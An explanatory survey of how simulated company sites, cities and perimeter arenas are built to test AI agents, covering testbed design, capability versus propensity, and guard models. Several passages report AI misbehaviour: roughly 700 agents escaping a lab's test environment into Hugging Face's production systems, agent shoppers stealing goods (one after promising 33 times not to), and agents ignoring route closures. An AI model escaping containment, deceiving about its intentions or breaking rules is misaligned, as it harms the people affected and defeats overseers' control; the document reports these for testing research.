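# Simulated company sites as testbeds for AI agents: how they are built and what they show

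## What a simulated compound is and what it tests

A simulated compound is a software model of a company site with doors, staff and guards, and sometimes of the city around it. Researchers place an AI agent in it and score the agent's behaviour. The agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude, running in a loop. A program describes a situation to the model, the model replies with an action, and the program works out what follows and describes the new situation. Researchers call any simulated world, together with its tasks, rules and scoring, a testbed.

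Simulated compounds are of practical interest because companies are giving agents more freedom. *We let AI agents break the rules on Black Friday* (Dumey, 2026) lists Anthropic, Instinct, Meta and OpenAI as firms that have launched agents that act before anyone asks them to. An employer who wants to know how such an agent will behave in a building full of locked rooms and people can test it in a simulated building first.

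### One turn on an invented site

An invented company, for example, might have a single building. A gate leads from the street to the lobby, where a receptionist sits. A corridor runs behind the lobby, with a laboratory on one side and a server room on the other. One guard stands at the gate and another patrols between the lobby and the corridor.

The simplest way to store this is a location graph, a map that records places and the connections between them, but not distances or lines of sight. This one has six places and five connections. The program also keeps the world state, the full record of where everything is and what has happened. It includes which doors are locked, what the receptionist has heard, and the current time, 16:40. The receptionist and the guards are non-player characters (NPCs), a term from video games for simulated people the tested agent does not control.

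The agent could play a courier who has to hand a replacement part to someone in the laboratory by five o'clock. In *VirtualCrime*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a text world where language models play criminals, and its mechanics work just as well for a courier.

The courier is in the lobby, so the program sends the agent only what is visible there: the receptionist, the telephone and the corridor door. The second guard is in the corridor, so he is part of the world state but not the observation, and the agent has to act without knowing about him. The agent replies in a fixed format that gives a verb, a description, who carries out the action, on whom, and how much time it may take. In this case, it asks the receptionist to ring the laboratory and allows two minutes.

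The next step is adjudication, or deciding whether the action succeeds and what follows from it. Tang and colleagues use a judge model for this, a second language model that reads the full world state. It checks whether the action is feasible and lists the possible outcomes, usually one to four, with probabilities that add up to 1. For the phone call, it might assign 0.7 to a technician coming down, 0.2 to nobody answering, and 0.1 to the receptionist wanting to see a delivery note first. The program then draws one outcome at random. Anything physically impossible fails with probability 1, so the courier cannot open a locked door just by saying he has the key.

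Suppose nobody answers. The clock moves to 16:42, and the unanswered call goes into the receptionist's history. The NPCs also act, and the guard walks back into the lobby. In VirtualCrime, another language model writes these changes, and ordinary code rejects impossible ones, such as a person jumping between two unconnected rooms. The next observation includes the guard, and the cycle repeats until the courier has delivered the part, the guards have sent him away, or it is five o'clock. One complete attempt is called a run.

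A fixed rule can adjudicate instead of a language model. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates a control room where five language-model operators run an abstract plant while an outside attacker sends them messages. At every tick, a fixed rule computes the plant's next state.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

Many researchers would call the courier's building a sandbox, but they also use that word for something quite different. In computer security, a sandbox restricts what an untrusted program may do and which resources it can reach (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026, *AI Sandboxes*). "Containment" is a less confusing name for this isolation. AI researchers also call simulators and supervised trials sandboxes, whether or not they isolate anything.

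NRT-Bench is a sandbox in both senses. Its control room is simulated, and the whole system runs inside one software container with no outgoing internet connection, so researchers can safely expose it to arbitrary attack code. But a detailed simulated office can also run on a machine with open internet access, and a well-sealed container may hold only a programming exercise. Singh and colleagues list the model of the environment and the boundary around the experiment separately in their formal description of a test set-up.

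The guards on the simulated site can turn the courier away from the simulated server room, but they can't stop an agent from escaping onto the real computer that hosts the simulation. Dumey recounts a real escape in July 2026, when roughly 700 agents got out of the test environment of a frontier lab (one of the few companies that build the most advanced models) and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

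### Can it, would it, and does the site hold?

Suppose the agent playing the courier has not reached the laboratory by five. It may not have been capable enough, or the site may be hard to get into. It may also have been able to slip through the corridor door but waited in the lobby because the receptionist asked it to. The designer cannot tell from one run which explanation is right, and so has to decide beforehand what the testbed is for.

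Capability is what an agent can do when it tries. To measure it on the simulated site, the experimenter tells the agent exactly what the task is, gives it a badge and a floor plan, permits every route and counts its deliveries. The set-up should remove every reason for reluctance, because an agent that holds back may deliver less than it could.

Propensity is what an agent tends to do when several courses are open to it, so the experimenter has to leave several open. The laboratory does not pick up, the receptionist asks the courier to wait, and the corridor door stands ajar. Nobody mentions the door. If it were locked, an agent that stayed put would reveal nothing about its inclinations, and if the instructions told the agent to go through, the run would measure obedience. (VirtualCrime assigns its models the criminal role, so it does not test whether a model would turn to crime unprompted,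 as Tang and colleagues say themselves.)

Propensity tests are also scored differently from capability tests, because extra capability should not make a task harder, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A reckless courier walks through the open door, and an over-cautious one waits in the lobby until five without asking for help. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) models this mathematically, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to 28 propensities on a scale from −3 to +3. Each test item has a lower and an upper bound. If capabilities and other propensities play no part, a system should get the item right when its position on the scale falls between the bounds, and wrong otherwise. For risk aversion, the item with the open door might have bounds of −1 and +2. A standard model for capability tests is a special case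 in which items have, in effect, no upper bound.

A capability score is a poor guide to how a courier agent will act when it finds a door open. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* reports predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capability profiles. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if given dangerous tools, finds that general capability is largely unrelated to how safely a model behaves under pressure.

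World Wide Technology, the firm Dumey works for, ran something close to the open-door test in a simulated shop. Twelve agents played shoppers, one the manager and one a reseller, on a Black Friday morning with too few discounted goods for everyone. In the strict version they could only queue, buy, bargain and trade. In the permissive one they could also take goods from each other. The firm counted four thefts when the rules merely permitted theft, nine when it told shoppers to get the item no matter what, and 17 when it added that the rules did not matter. Even in that last condition, 81 of 96 shoppers never stole. Across all three, one lab's models committed 29 of the 30 thefts. Models from all four labs (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) played every role, so this looks like a difference in propensity to steal. One shopper promised 33 times not to take anyone's goods and then stole a television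 in the last minute, which is a good reason to score agents on what they do rather than what they say. However, the firm reported these results itself and did not reveal which labs built the models that stole, and Dumey says that eight mornings per condition are too few to rank the labs.

A simulated compound can also test the site's defences rather than the agent. The experimenter keeps the same intruder from run to run and changes the site, for example by keeping the second guard in the corridor or locking the corridor door at half past four. The experimenter then records whether the guards notice the intruder, how long the doors delay it, and who reaches the server room first. The intruder has to be skilled, because even poor guards can stop a weak one. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) tests robot patrols with a machine-learning adversary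 that watches the robots and then tries to enter a secure area undetected within a limited time. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a 3D model of a nuclear power plant with fences, vehicle exclusion zones and guard towers. Its intrusion simulation, still in development, is meant to help improve patrols by calculating interception routes and barrier delays. The simulation uses robots and drones rather than language-model agents.

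### Why simulate at all

The obvious reason to simulate a site is danger. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical bodies, notes that researchers cannot directly evaluate many of the most serious risks in the real world, because a failure may injure or kill somebody. Few companies would allow an experimental machine to operate among their guards. Even a harmless test would be expensive, since the laboratory would have to stop work for it. *iFAN Ecosystem* cites nuclear plants as sites where training on the real equipment is either prohibited or very costly.

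A simulation is also easy to restart. This is important for testing language models, because the same model can act differently each time it enters the same lobby. If the courier goes through the open door in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in ten runs is only 18%, and it takes about 150 runs to reach 95%. World Wide Technology ran its simulated shop 72 times.

Between runs, the experimenter can change one thing, such as locking a door, swapping the model or adding a sentence to the instructions, and keep everything else the same. A real shop can't be rerun under identical conditions. World Wide Technology rotated the four labs' models through every role in equal numbers, so that no lab's model was always the reseller.

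The drawback of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour or performance in simulation and in the physical world. The gap depends on fidelity, meaning how closely a feature of the simulation matches the real thing, and fidelity can be poor even for ordinary features. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran matching commands in a simulated smart home and a real one. The simulator passed all 240 light trials, but a camera in the real home caught 42 sub-second failures, such as a lamp that was still on a tenth of a second after the command to switch it off. That delay wouldn't matter for most purposes, but a receptionist is much more complex than a lamp and may be harder to simulate accurately.

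### Where the compound sits among other sandboxes

Singh and colleagues sort AI sandboxes into five types. The invented site could take the form of any of them.

| Type | What it would mean for the invented site | Weakness according to Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based | The building and its people exist only in software | Users claim more than the gap to reality allows |
| Digital twin | The model receives live data from a real building | The data links widen the room for attack or create false confidence |
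| Adversarial or security | Somebody attacks the site in a contained setting while monitors record the defence | The attacker model is too narrow, or physical consequences are missing |
| Regulatory | An authority supervises a limited trial | People mistake taking part for technical validation |
| Agent-based | A language-model agent works through tools and messages in a world that remembers what it did | Physical, legal and privacy consequences drop out |

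The types overlap. A simulated compound is both simulation-based and agent-based, and it also takes on the security role when someone plays the intruder. It would need a live link to a real building to count as a digital twin, and a supervising authority to count as regulatory. According to Singh and colleagues, a combined set-up takes on the obligations of every interface it adds.

No published system seems to combine a realistic city, a guarded company site inside it, and agents running on the most advanced models that move through both. The nearest systems each cover a part. *GenWorld* (2026) models a synthetic city down to single buildings, with households, schools and workplaces, but to run at scale it uses lookup tables prepared in advance instead of live calls to a language model. *SimWorld* (2025) places language-model agents in a generated city with physical and social dynamics.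 Both model cities in general rather than attempts to get past a guard. VirtualCrime has guards who investigate and raise the alarm, and one of its 11 maps is a robotics company, but each map is a separate world of about 16 locations with no city outside. iFAN includes fences but no language models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for research proposals, treats the lack of realistic and reproducible testbeds as the bottleneck for safety work on many interacting agents.

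There are three main views on how to proceed. One is to cast the model as the intruder and see how far it gets, as Tang and colleagues do. Another is to run agents in a simulated town for weeks and watch what develops. The start-up Emergence did this with ten agents in each of five worlds for 15 days, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. The third is to check every simulation against physical trials. Its proponents can point to tasks like the one Anthropic describes from Andon Labs' Drone-Bench, in which an agent has to make a drone find and follow a designated person in an office.

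## Modelling the site, the city and what the agent sees

The location graph of the courier's building has no distances, so it can't show how long a walk takes. Suppose the corridor is 40 metres long and a guard passes every 60 seconds. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, the courier needs about 29 seconds to cross. If he sets off at a random moment, he meets the guard in about 48% of runs (29 divided by 60). If he waits until the guard has just gone, he reaches the far end with 31 seconds to spare. An agent that works this out should score higher than one that sets off at random, and a simulation in metres and seconds makes it possible to score them differently.

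In a location graph, the whole crossing takes one turn, so the timing within it is lost. If a turn represents a minute, the guard passes during every crossing. If the program only checks who is in the corridor at the end of a turn, the courier may slip past every time. Waiting makes no difference in either case, because the result depends on how the program handles turns.

Models more detailed than the location graph avoid this, but they need more data and usually cost more to run. They are the two-dimensional grid, the synthetic city that records individual buildings, and the three-dimensional engine that renders what a camera would see.

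### Location graphs and grids

A location graph needs only a floor plan, which can be invented. The agent only reads and writes text, so each turn takes one call to its model and perhaps a few more for the judge model and the NPCs. The graph cannot represent where in a room somebody is standing, or whether a guard at one end of a corridor can see the other end.

The designer can restore the missing time by writing "29 seconds" on the corridor's connection, giving the guard a timetable, and using ordinary code to calculate whether someone using the corridor would meet the guard. This is probably the easiest worthwhile improvement to a text-only compound, though it doesn't model lines of sight.

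*Minimal Local Simulation Foundations for LLM- and VLM-Driven Agents* (Hyodo, 2026) describes a deliberately small grid simulation for teaching and prototyping. It uses no real-world data. A settings file places a café and a library on a square of 51 by 51 cells, and 20 language-model agents start at random positions. An agent can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. Agents receive numbers rather than judgements, so an agent in the café learns how many people are inside and how many the café holds, but not that the café is crowded.

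In each step, the agents exchange messages and then all move at once. Two agents can talk only if they are close together and either in the same place or both outdoors, so a building's walls block conversation. Perception is cruder because it depends only on distance. When a fire breaks out, agents within a fixed radius learn its position and intensity, and everyone else has to hear about it from another agent. A guard modelled this way would notice an intruder through a wall unless the designer added a check for obstacles.

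The program runs on an ordinary desktop computer with a small local model, but it makes two model calls per agent in every step, one about messages and one about movement. If each cell were 1.4 metres wide and each step lasted a second, the courier would need 29 steps and 58 model calls to get down the corridor. It would be more sensible to let code handle the walking. Hyodo offers the example run only as a demonstration, and nobody can repeat it exactly because the settings do not fix the random starting positions.

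### A city of individual buildings

Making two model calls per person per second would be impractical for a whole city. *GenWorld* works with whole buildings instead of cells. It models Higashihiroshima in Japan, with 196,608 synthetic residents in 89,988 households.

The city model starts from public data. The Japanese census gives totals for each small district, and OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, supplies the roads and more than 45,000 building outlines. Other sources cover land use, elevation and the catchment areas of 85 schools.

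The census totals say how many people fall into each age band and how many are male or female, so the developers had to estimate the combinations. They used iterative proportional fitting, which starts with a rough table and alternately rescales its rows and columns until both match the totals. Take an invented district with 60 adults and 40 children, of whom 55 are female and 45 male. Starting from equal weights, matching the ages gives 30 women, 30 men, 20 girls and 20 boys. That makes 50 females, so the female column goes up by a tenth and the male column goes down by a tenth, to 33, 27, 22 and 18. Both sets of totals now match. (With equal starting weights the method assumes that age and gender are unrelated, so it would miss a surplus of elderly women.)

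The program then draws individuals from the table, groups them into households and gives the workers occupations, again to match the census. It places households in residential buildings with room for them. Pupils go to the school for their district or, failing that, the nearest one. The program assigns workplaces with a gravity model, in which the chance that person *i* works at site *j* is proportional to *A*<sub>*j*</sub> × *d*<sub>*ij*</sub><sup>−β</sup>. *A* is the number of jobs at the site, *d* is its distance from the person's home, and β sets how sharply the chance falls with distance. If β were 2, a site twice as far away would need four times as many jobs to be equally likely. Sites that do not suit the person's occupation, or have no jobs left, get a probability of zero.

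To decide what each resident does, the program describes the resident to a language model in coarse categories, offers a closed list of options and requires the answer in a fixed format. In one question, the model chooses the shape of the day, such as home, work, leisure, home, from six templates for weekdays or six for weekends. In another, it chooses which activities the resident prefers within each part of the day. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is valid and feasible. For example, sleeping requires residential land and shopping requires commercial land. If an answer fails the check, the program substitutes a fixed safe action. If a whole plan becomes impossible, the resident goes home and stays there until the next planning time. Start times and durations come from a national survey of how people spend their days, because language models tend to produce odd schedules.

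Even with short answers, calling a model for every decision would be impractical. If 200,000 residents each decide every 15 minutes, one simulated day needs 19.2 million calls. At half a second to two seconds per call, running them one after another would take between 111 and 444 days.

The developers therefore ask all the questions beforehand. They sort residents into three age groups and nine occupation groups, which gives 54 combinations with two types of day. For each combination, an open model (Gemma 3 27B) scores every option from 0 to 10, ten times. The program averages each option's scores and divides the averages by their sum to get probabilities. For example, averages of 8, 4 and 4 become 50%, 25% and 25%. The program stores the probabilities in a lookup table, and during the simulation each resident draws from the relevant row. A lookup takes about half a microsecond, so 19.2 million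 of them take around ten seconds, not counting movement and other updates.

This clever arrangement also changes how residents behave. If one option scores 8 and the only alternative scores 2, residents choose the lower-scoring one a fifth of the time, whereas a model asked directly might never choose it. The developers have not compared the table's choices with fresh answers from the model. The city also has only 27 kinds of decision-maker, so office workers aged 25 and 60 draw from the same row of the table.

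The developers compared the synthetic city with the census across 185 districts. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. It averaged 0.030 for age, 0.027 for household size and 0.097 for occupation. All the private households found a home, and 99.5% of the students in scope found a school. These are good figures, but they mostly confirm that the fitting worked, because the census also supplied the inputs. The daily schedules correlate at more than 0.86 with survey data, but that survey also supplied their timings, so this result too is mostly a check on the fitting.

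Mobile-phone data is a harder test, and the simulated city matches it much less closely. The median synthetic commute is 10.09 km, against 5.00 km for 7,525 real commuters. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.359, which means that the shares of synthetic and real commuters living within a given distance of work differ by up to about 36 percentage points. The longest commutes match well (the 90th percentile is about 19 km in both), but the model has too few people who work near home, even though the developers calibrated β on mobility data. They accept that the city is not ready to forecast traffic or evacuations.

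In an evacuation test, the developers sounded an alarm at 15:00 on a simulated weekday. All 1,000 residents were at home by the first check, also at 15:00, and stayed there until midnight. A fixed rule produced this response, and real people would presumably have been slower and less obedient.

For a simulated compound, such a city could supply plausible background on how many people work at the site, where they live and when the streets are busy. It could not supply the site itself, because *GenWorld* assigns workers to plots of land rather than to buildings and has no corridors or doors. Its usual time step is 15 minutes, which is too long to track the guard in the corridor, who would pass 15 times in that period. The table also has no row for a resident who sees the courier climb a fence, so any simulated person who has to react to the tested agent needs live model calls or purpose-written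 rules.

Simulators can also reduce the computation a city requires without using lookup tables. *CityBehavEx* (2026) reports simulating 100,000 agents for 75 days in under an hour on a single consumer graphics card. Its developers say that recent simulators that rely on repeated model calls need several days to simulate 500 agents for one week.

### Three-dimensional engines

A three-dimensional engine, usually borrowed from video games, stores surfaces and calculates the view from a camera at any point. It can also stop people walking through walls. *SimWorld* uses Unreal Engine 5 and generates its cities from settings rather than from data about a real place. The program first grows a road network, then places buildings along the roads, rejecting any that overlap, and then adds trees, benches and parked cars. Users can also type a request for a new object, and a language model finds it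 in a library or has another program create it.

The agent in this city can receive camera images or only a structured list of objects and their positions. It can take single steps, or it can ask to sit on the nearest chair and let a planner work out the route. Opening a door is one of the built-in actions.

The developers tested it with a delivery business. Twenty agents bid for orders, carried them across town, and could spend their earnings on drinks and scooters. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the highest average profits, 69.48 and 69.07, but their profits varied widely between runs, and some agents bought scooters they never used. GPT-4o-mini earned nothing. These models are now old, so the ranking matters less than the set-up. The developers switched the graphics off for these experiments and used the planner to move the agents, so they were testing commercial judgement.

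It still needed a lot of computation. Each agent made two model requests per step, and each request used about 7,000 tokens (word fragments). If all 20 agents did this for all 5,000 steps, one simulation took 200,000 requests and about 1.4 billion tokens.

Other tests depend entirely on images. *FlySearch* (Pardyl, Matuszek and colleagues, 2025) had a model steer a simulated drone to find an object, such as a fire or a red pickup truck, in an Unreal city or forest. At each step the model received its altitude and a 500-by-500-pixel image of the ground, with a grid of coordinates drawn over it. It replied with a movement in metres along three axes, which an autopilot carried out. To succeed, the model had to declare the object found while the object was in view and no more than 10 metres below the drone. The simulator can run on a modern consumer graphics card.

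In the easier city scenes of *FlySearch*, untrained humans succeeded 67% of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 42%. In harder scenes that required a longer search, humans succeeded 61% of the time, but no model got above 6.5%. These results are now dated, and the benchmark doesn't seem to have been updated since. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FlySearch* record lists ten models, none from 2026.

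*UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a similar problem, this time on foot, in a Hong Kong rebuilt from government data in Unity, a rival to Unreal. The city's surface comes from aerial photographs, and a separate government map shows where pedestrians can walk. The agent gets a first-person view and can open a map that marks its position but no route. It has 150 steps and can walk, sprint, jump and look around, but each movement lasts at most two seconds. Human testers completed all 810 tasks within the same step limit.

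This table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the twelve models completed in August 2026. The direction questions had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Recognising things nearby | Judging directions | Short route to a visible goal | Route of several blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.3 | 58.3 | 48.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.5 | 58.3 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
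| Kimi K3 | 92.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.5 | 40.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.8 | 48.3 | 81.3 | 5.0 |

The models see well but still get lost. On the long routes, agents finished closer to the goal than they started in more than half of attempts, but they often walked into an obstacle and repeated the same move instead of going round it. When Ju and colleagues closed a path partway through a task, even the most compliant model, Claude Opus 5, respected the closure in only 47% of runs. These tasks differ from the drone search, so they do not show how much models have improved at it, but they suggest that keeping track of a route is still much harder for models than recognising what is in front of them.

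Free movement also lets agents do things the designer never listed. When GPT-5.5 was asked which bank stood next to a certain pharmacy, it found the answer but cut straight across the road instead of using the marked crossing. A location graph would have had no connection across the road, so the agent would have appeared to obey the law. Testing whether a courier agent takes shortcuts therefore requires an environment that allows them.

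In the Hong Kong model, the courier would need at least 15 movements to cross the corridor. The simulation pauses while the agent plans, so he could spend ten minutes on each step without the guard moving. *SimWorld* has a synchronous mode that also waits for every agent, which makes runs easier to repeat. Its asynchronous mode keeps the world running and collects actions every tenth of a second, so an agent that takes ten seconds to reply uses up a third of the time it has to cross. If the real agent will have to act in real time, a test that pauses the clock overstates how well it will perform.

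Aerial photographs capture roofs and façades but not corridors, so the designer of a realistic city model would have to add the inside of a company site by hand or reconstruct it from video. Agents can also fail to handle the physics. When Ju and colleagues added moving pedestrians, every AI model collided with somebody in at least 76% of runs.

None of these cities takes live data from real streets, so none is a digital twin in the strict sense. The term is popular, though, and Hyodo applies it to a fixed 3D model of a space-station module in which an agent looks for a logo. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes what a live connection could involve, with agents that read a city's sensors and databases and sometimes control its equipment, such as traffic signals. A compound connected like this could place its simulated staff where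 the real staff are. But if the connection worked in both directions, the agent could open a real door, and the designer would have to contain it.

### Does a more realistic picture make a better test?

The most realistic simulated streets are made from video of real ones. *360CityArena* (Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues, 2026) joins 602 pieces of 360-degree video into a walkable version of Akihabara, a shopping district in Tokyo, including its crowds and neon signs. The agent can only move along the filmed paths, which form a location graph of 193 points and 305 connections, and it can't touch anything. Humans completed 77.3% of the tasks and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 17.1%, so the environment is a hard test of navigation, but it can't be used to test whether an agent would, for example, open a door.

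A testbed can therefore have visual realism without spatial detail, or the reverse. The Hong Kong experiments help to show when visual realism matters. Ju and colleagues repeated the same tasks at the same places under different light and weather. At dusk, all twelve models got worse at answering questions about their surroundings, and their average accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.7%. Success on short routes fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and two of the models did slightly better. A designer who doesn't simulate dusk will therefore overestimate how well an agent answers such questions, but will judge its ability to walk to a visible goal roughly correctly.

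Some questions about a compound need good images, such as whether the agent can read a badge, tell a guard from a visitor, or spot a camera in poor light. A written description would give the answer away. Good images are also needed for any agent that will eventually control a robot or a drone, since it will have to work from a camera.

Modelling timing and concealment requires geometry instead. Whether the guard meets the courier depends on distances and times, and whether the guard could see the courier from the lobby depends on where the walls are. Code can calculate both from a floor plan without rendering any images.

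For questions about propensity, realistic graphics can make the test worse. Suppose the designer wants to know whether the courier will walk through a door left ajar. In text, every agent can reach the door, so every run is informative. In a rendered building, some agents will get stuck on obstacles. If only half of them reach the door, the designer needs twice as many runs, and a model that navigates badly will look well behaved. The same applies to asking permission, persuading the receptionist or planning a route around people's schedules. Text with a proper clock seems good enough for all of these, at least as a starting point.

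One objection is that an agent might behave differently when it sees a door than when it reads about one. Designers could check this by running the same scene both ways. *SimWorld* already supplies both camera images and structured descriptions of the same world, so they would not need a new simulator. They would start each run with the courier in front of the open door, so that navigation played no part, and compare how often he went through with each kind of input.

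## Modelling guards, staff and the outcome of actions

With a floor plan and a clock, the designer can calculate when the patrolling guard will meet the courier. The simulation also needs rules for what the guard does next, such as asking for a badge, calling a colleague or walking on, and for whether he succeeds if he tries to stop the courier. The designer's choice of rules can change an agent's score even if the agent behaves the same way.

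### Three kinds of simulated guard

The simplest guard follows fixed rules, such as walking the corridor every 60 seconds, challenging anyone without a badge, and calling the gate if they refuse to leave. He always does the same thing in the same situation, he costs almost nothing to run, and the designer can read the rules to see why he acted. But the designer has to foresee every situation. If the courier explains that the laboratory is expecting him, the guard needs a rule for that. In practice the designer would probably give the agent a short menu of options, such as showing a delivery note or asking for a phone call. An agent can't persuade this guard to depart from his rules, so being persuasive doesn't raise its score.

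A learned policy is a program, usually a neural network, that acquires its behaviour through training. It may practise in thousands of simulated runs and receive a reward for each intruder it stops, or it may copy another method. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) mentions defenders that learned to imitate an algorithm for matching defenders to intruders, using only what each defender could perceive nearby. After training, such a guard decides quickly and with little computation, and the designer can repeat a run by fixing the random numbers. But training takes computing time, and a designer who moves a door may have to train the guard again. A policy that has only received positions and speeds can't respond to a sentence. A learned guard may also be helpless against a kind of intruder it never met in training, which would make any agent that behaved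 that way look more capable than it is.

A language model can play the receptionist from a description of the job, without training, and can discuss the delivery with the courier. However, every decision requires a model call, and the answer may differ between runs. The model may also be too agreeable, or invent a room number for the laboratory that contradicts the world state. If the courier gets past a gullible receptionist, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent's skill. Designers who compare agents should therefore keep the receptionist's model and instructions the same. They could then repeat some runs with a different model as the receptionist to see whether the agents' ranking changes.

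Ullah and colleagues made 160,788 model calls in 900 runs, or about 179 per run, and each run simulated at most 40 seconds. Calling the model only when something happens, such as the courier speaking, would greatly reduce the number.

Ullah and colleagues also partly solved the problem of repeatability by storing every model reply with a code computed from the exact request, so anyone can replay their runs without calling a model. This helps with checking published results but not with testing a new agent, because once the agent does something different, the request changes and no stored reply matches it.

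These methods also work well together. Code can move the receptionist and enforce the locks, while a language model writes what the receptionist says and picks an action from a list: ring the laboratory, ask for a delivery note, call the guard, or let the visitor through. The model can still choose badly, but it can't open a door the receptionist has no key for.

### Language models defending a perimeter

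Experiments published by Ullah and colleagues in October 2026 show how much such restrictions can matter. Four simulated drones defend a star-shaped region in a flat, square arena 100 units wide. Two or four intruders start about 90 units away and win if any of them enters the region within 40 seconds. Each drone can detect opponents only within a 60-degree cone that reaches 35 units.

A small, cheap language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) helps decide once a second whether each defender should chase an intruder, hold a position or scout. A conventional controller turns the decision into movement ten times a second. The intruders run on the same model but can only attack or evade.

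Ullah and colleagues organised the defenders in three ways. In the commander team, one drone's model gives orders to the whole team. In the independent team, each drone scores its tasks with a formula that subtracts penalties for factors such as distance from the value of the task. The drone's model then adjusts the scores, and the drone takes the highest-scoring task. The consensus team uses the same scores but holds an automatic auction, which normally gives each task to only one drone. Each team played from 30 sets of starting positions, with both numbers of intruders and under five radio network conditions.

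Excluding runs with falsified reports, intruders got in during 32% of the commander team's runs, 29% of the independent team's and 15% of the consensus team's. Most of the difference came from runs with four intruders. The independent drones kept chasing the same targets. On a perfect network, at least two of them shared a task in 68% of checks, whereas the consensus drones never did. The commander instead neglected scouting, ordering it in only 16 of 39,077 task assignments, and intruders went unseen 59% of the time, compared with 41% for the consensus team. The commander team was also hurt most by short radio range, with its breach rate rising by 18 percentage points (though with a 95% interval of 1 to 36), while the consensus team's fell by 2.

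All three teams of guards used the same language model against the same kind of intruder, but the intruders were about twice as successful against the commander team as against the auction team. A rating of the intruders would therefore depend partly on how the guards divided the work, so a published test has to include that as well as which model played the guards.

Ullah and colleagues then changed how much the model could decide. In the restricted version, it chose among prepared options. It could give a known intruder low, medium or high priority, but it could not remove the option to chase. The formula valued any chase at 1.2 or more before deductions, whereas holding a position was worth at most 0.55 by default. In the freer version, the model set 12 weights in the formula itself and could reduce a chase's value to zero. The cheap model let intruders in during 53% of runs in the freer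 version, up from 15% in the restricted one. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did better in the freer version. With four intruders and a perfect network, it let them in during 7 of 30 runs, against 23 of 30 for the cheap model. This is a good reason to limit guards run by a cheap model to prepared options.

Intruders in the arena can't speak to defenders, so the study doesn't test persuasion. It comes closest in a condition where one defender sends false reports that place an intruder 10 units from its true position. The commander accepted at least one false report in 55 of 60 runs.

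In a smaller experiment on disguise, Ullah and colleagues gave the defenders' models a picture of every object in the air and added a bird and two civilian drones. When the intruders' pictures showed drones built from preserved birds, GPT-6.1 Sol ignored the intruders in 59% of its decisions as a member of the consensus team and 61% as commander, compared with 1% and 16% when the pictures showed ordinary drones. Adding one sentence to the instructions, warning that intruders might be disguised as birds, reduced the rates for disguised drones to 0% and 25%. The cheap model improved much less. There were only five starting positions, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the warning had a very large effect on the stronger model. A designer who adds "visitors sometimes carry false badges" to a guard's instructions may make the site much harder to enter, and should publish the wording with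 the results.

### Can a few rules do as well?

A simple rule-based guard can compete with some language models. In July 2026, Acharya, Goyette and colleagues compared the two in a similar flat arena in *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion*. Four defenders faced one to four attackers for up to 60 seconds. Every three or five seconds, a planner assigned each defender to guard the edge, scout, ram an attacker or help capture one. Ramming stopped the attacker but also disabled the defender. Capturing disabled no defenders but required two of them at once.

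When the defenders detected an attacker, the rule-based planner sent the closest ones after it and kept the rest at the edge. Acharya and colleagues did not claim this was a good strategy. The table combines results for both planning intervals, with 80 games per planner, and leaves out a sixth language model that often failed to answer in the required format.

| Planner | Games with a breach | Games that ran out of time | Breaches as a share of the other games |
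|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 19 | 45 | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 27 | 38% |
| Fixed rules | 23 | 22 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 28 | 54% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40 | 12 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 3 | 55% |

Acharya and colleagues read GPT-5 Nano's low number of breaches as a sign of well-timed or well-aimed assignments. But more than half of its games ran out of time, and in the rest it let attackers in about as often as Llama did. Whether it is fairer to count all games or only the finished ones depends on what would have happened if the unfinished games had continued. In the October study, time often ran out while intruders were still active, and in games with four intruders, 113 of the 161 survivors were still closing on the region. A time limit can therefore make guards look effective when they have only delayed a breach. On either measure, the fixed rules did better than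 at least three of the five language models, and they made no model calls.

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that each language model planned for both sides, so a low breach rate could mean that the model defends well or that it attacks badly. Under Gemini, for example, more than one attacker per game left the arena without reaching the region. Ullah and colleagues avoided this problem by having every team of defenders face the same opposing model. Since the July models are also old, the ranking is of little use. The result still suggests that designers should include a rule-based guard in their tests, because it takes few resources and shows whether the language model adds anything.

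Both arenas leave out most of what makes a company site difficult to guard. They have no walls, doors or floors, and a sensor never misses anything in its field of view. The October simulation also pauses while the models generate their responses. A call took a median of 2.0 seconds for the cheap model and 5.7 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, so neither could have made a decision every second in real time.

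The arenas also contain few innocent people. In the main October experiment, every object the defenders detect is an intruder, so a guard that attacks everything makes no mistakes. Acharya and colleagues added birds and civilian drones in a second experiment, but each object still had a 70% chance of being hostile. Even so, Gemini sent defenders after civilian drones 134 times in 80 games. On a real site, nearly everybody has a good reason to be there, and a guard who attacks a legitimate visitor, such as a courier, has failed.

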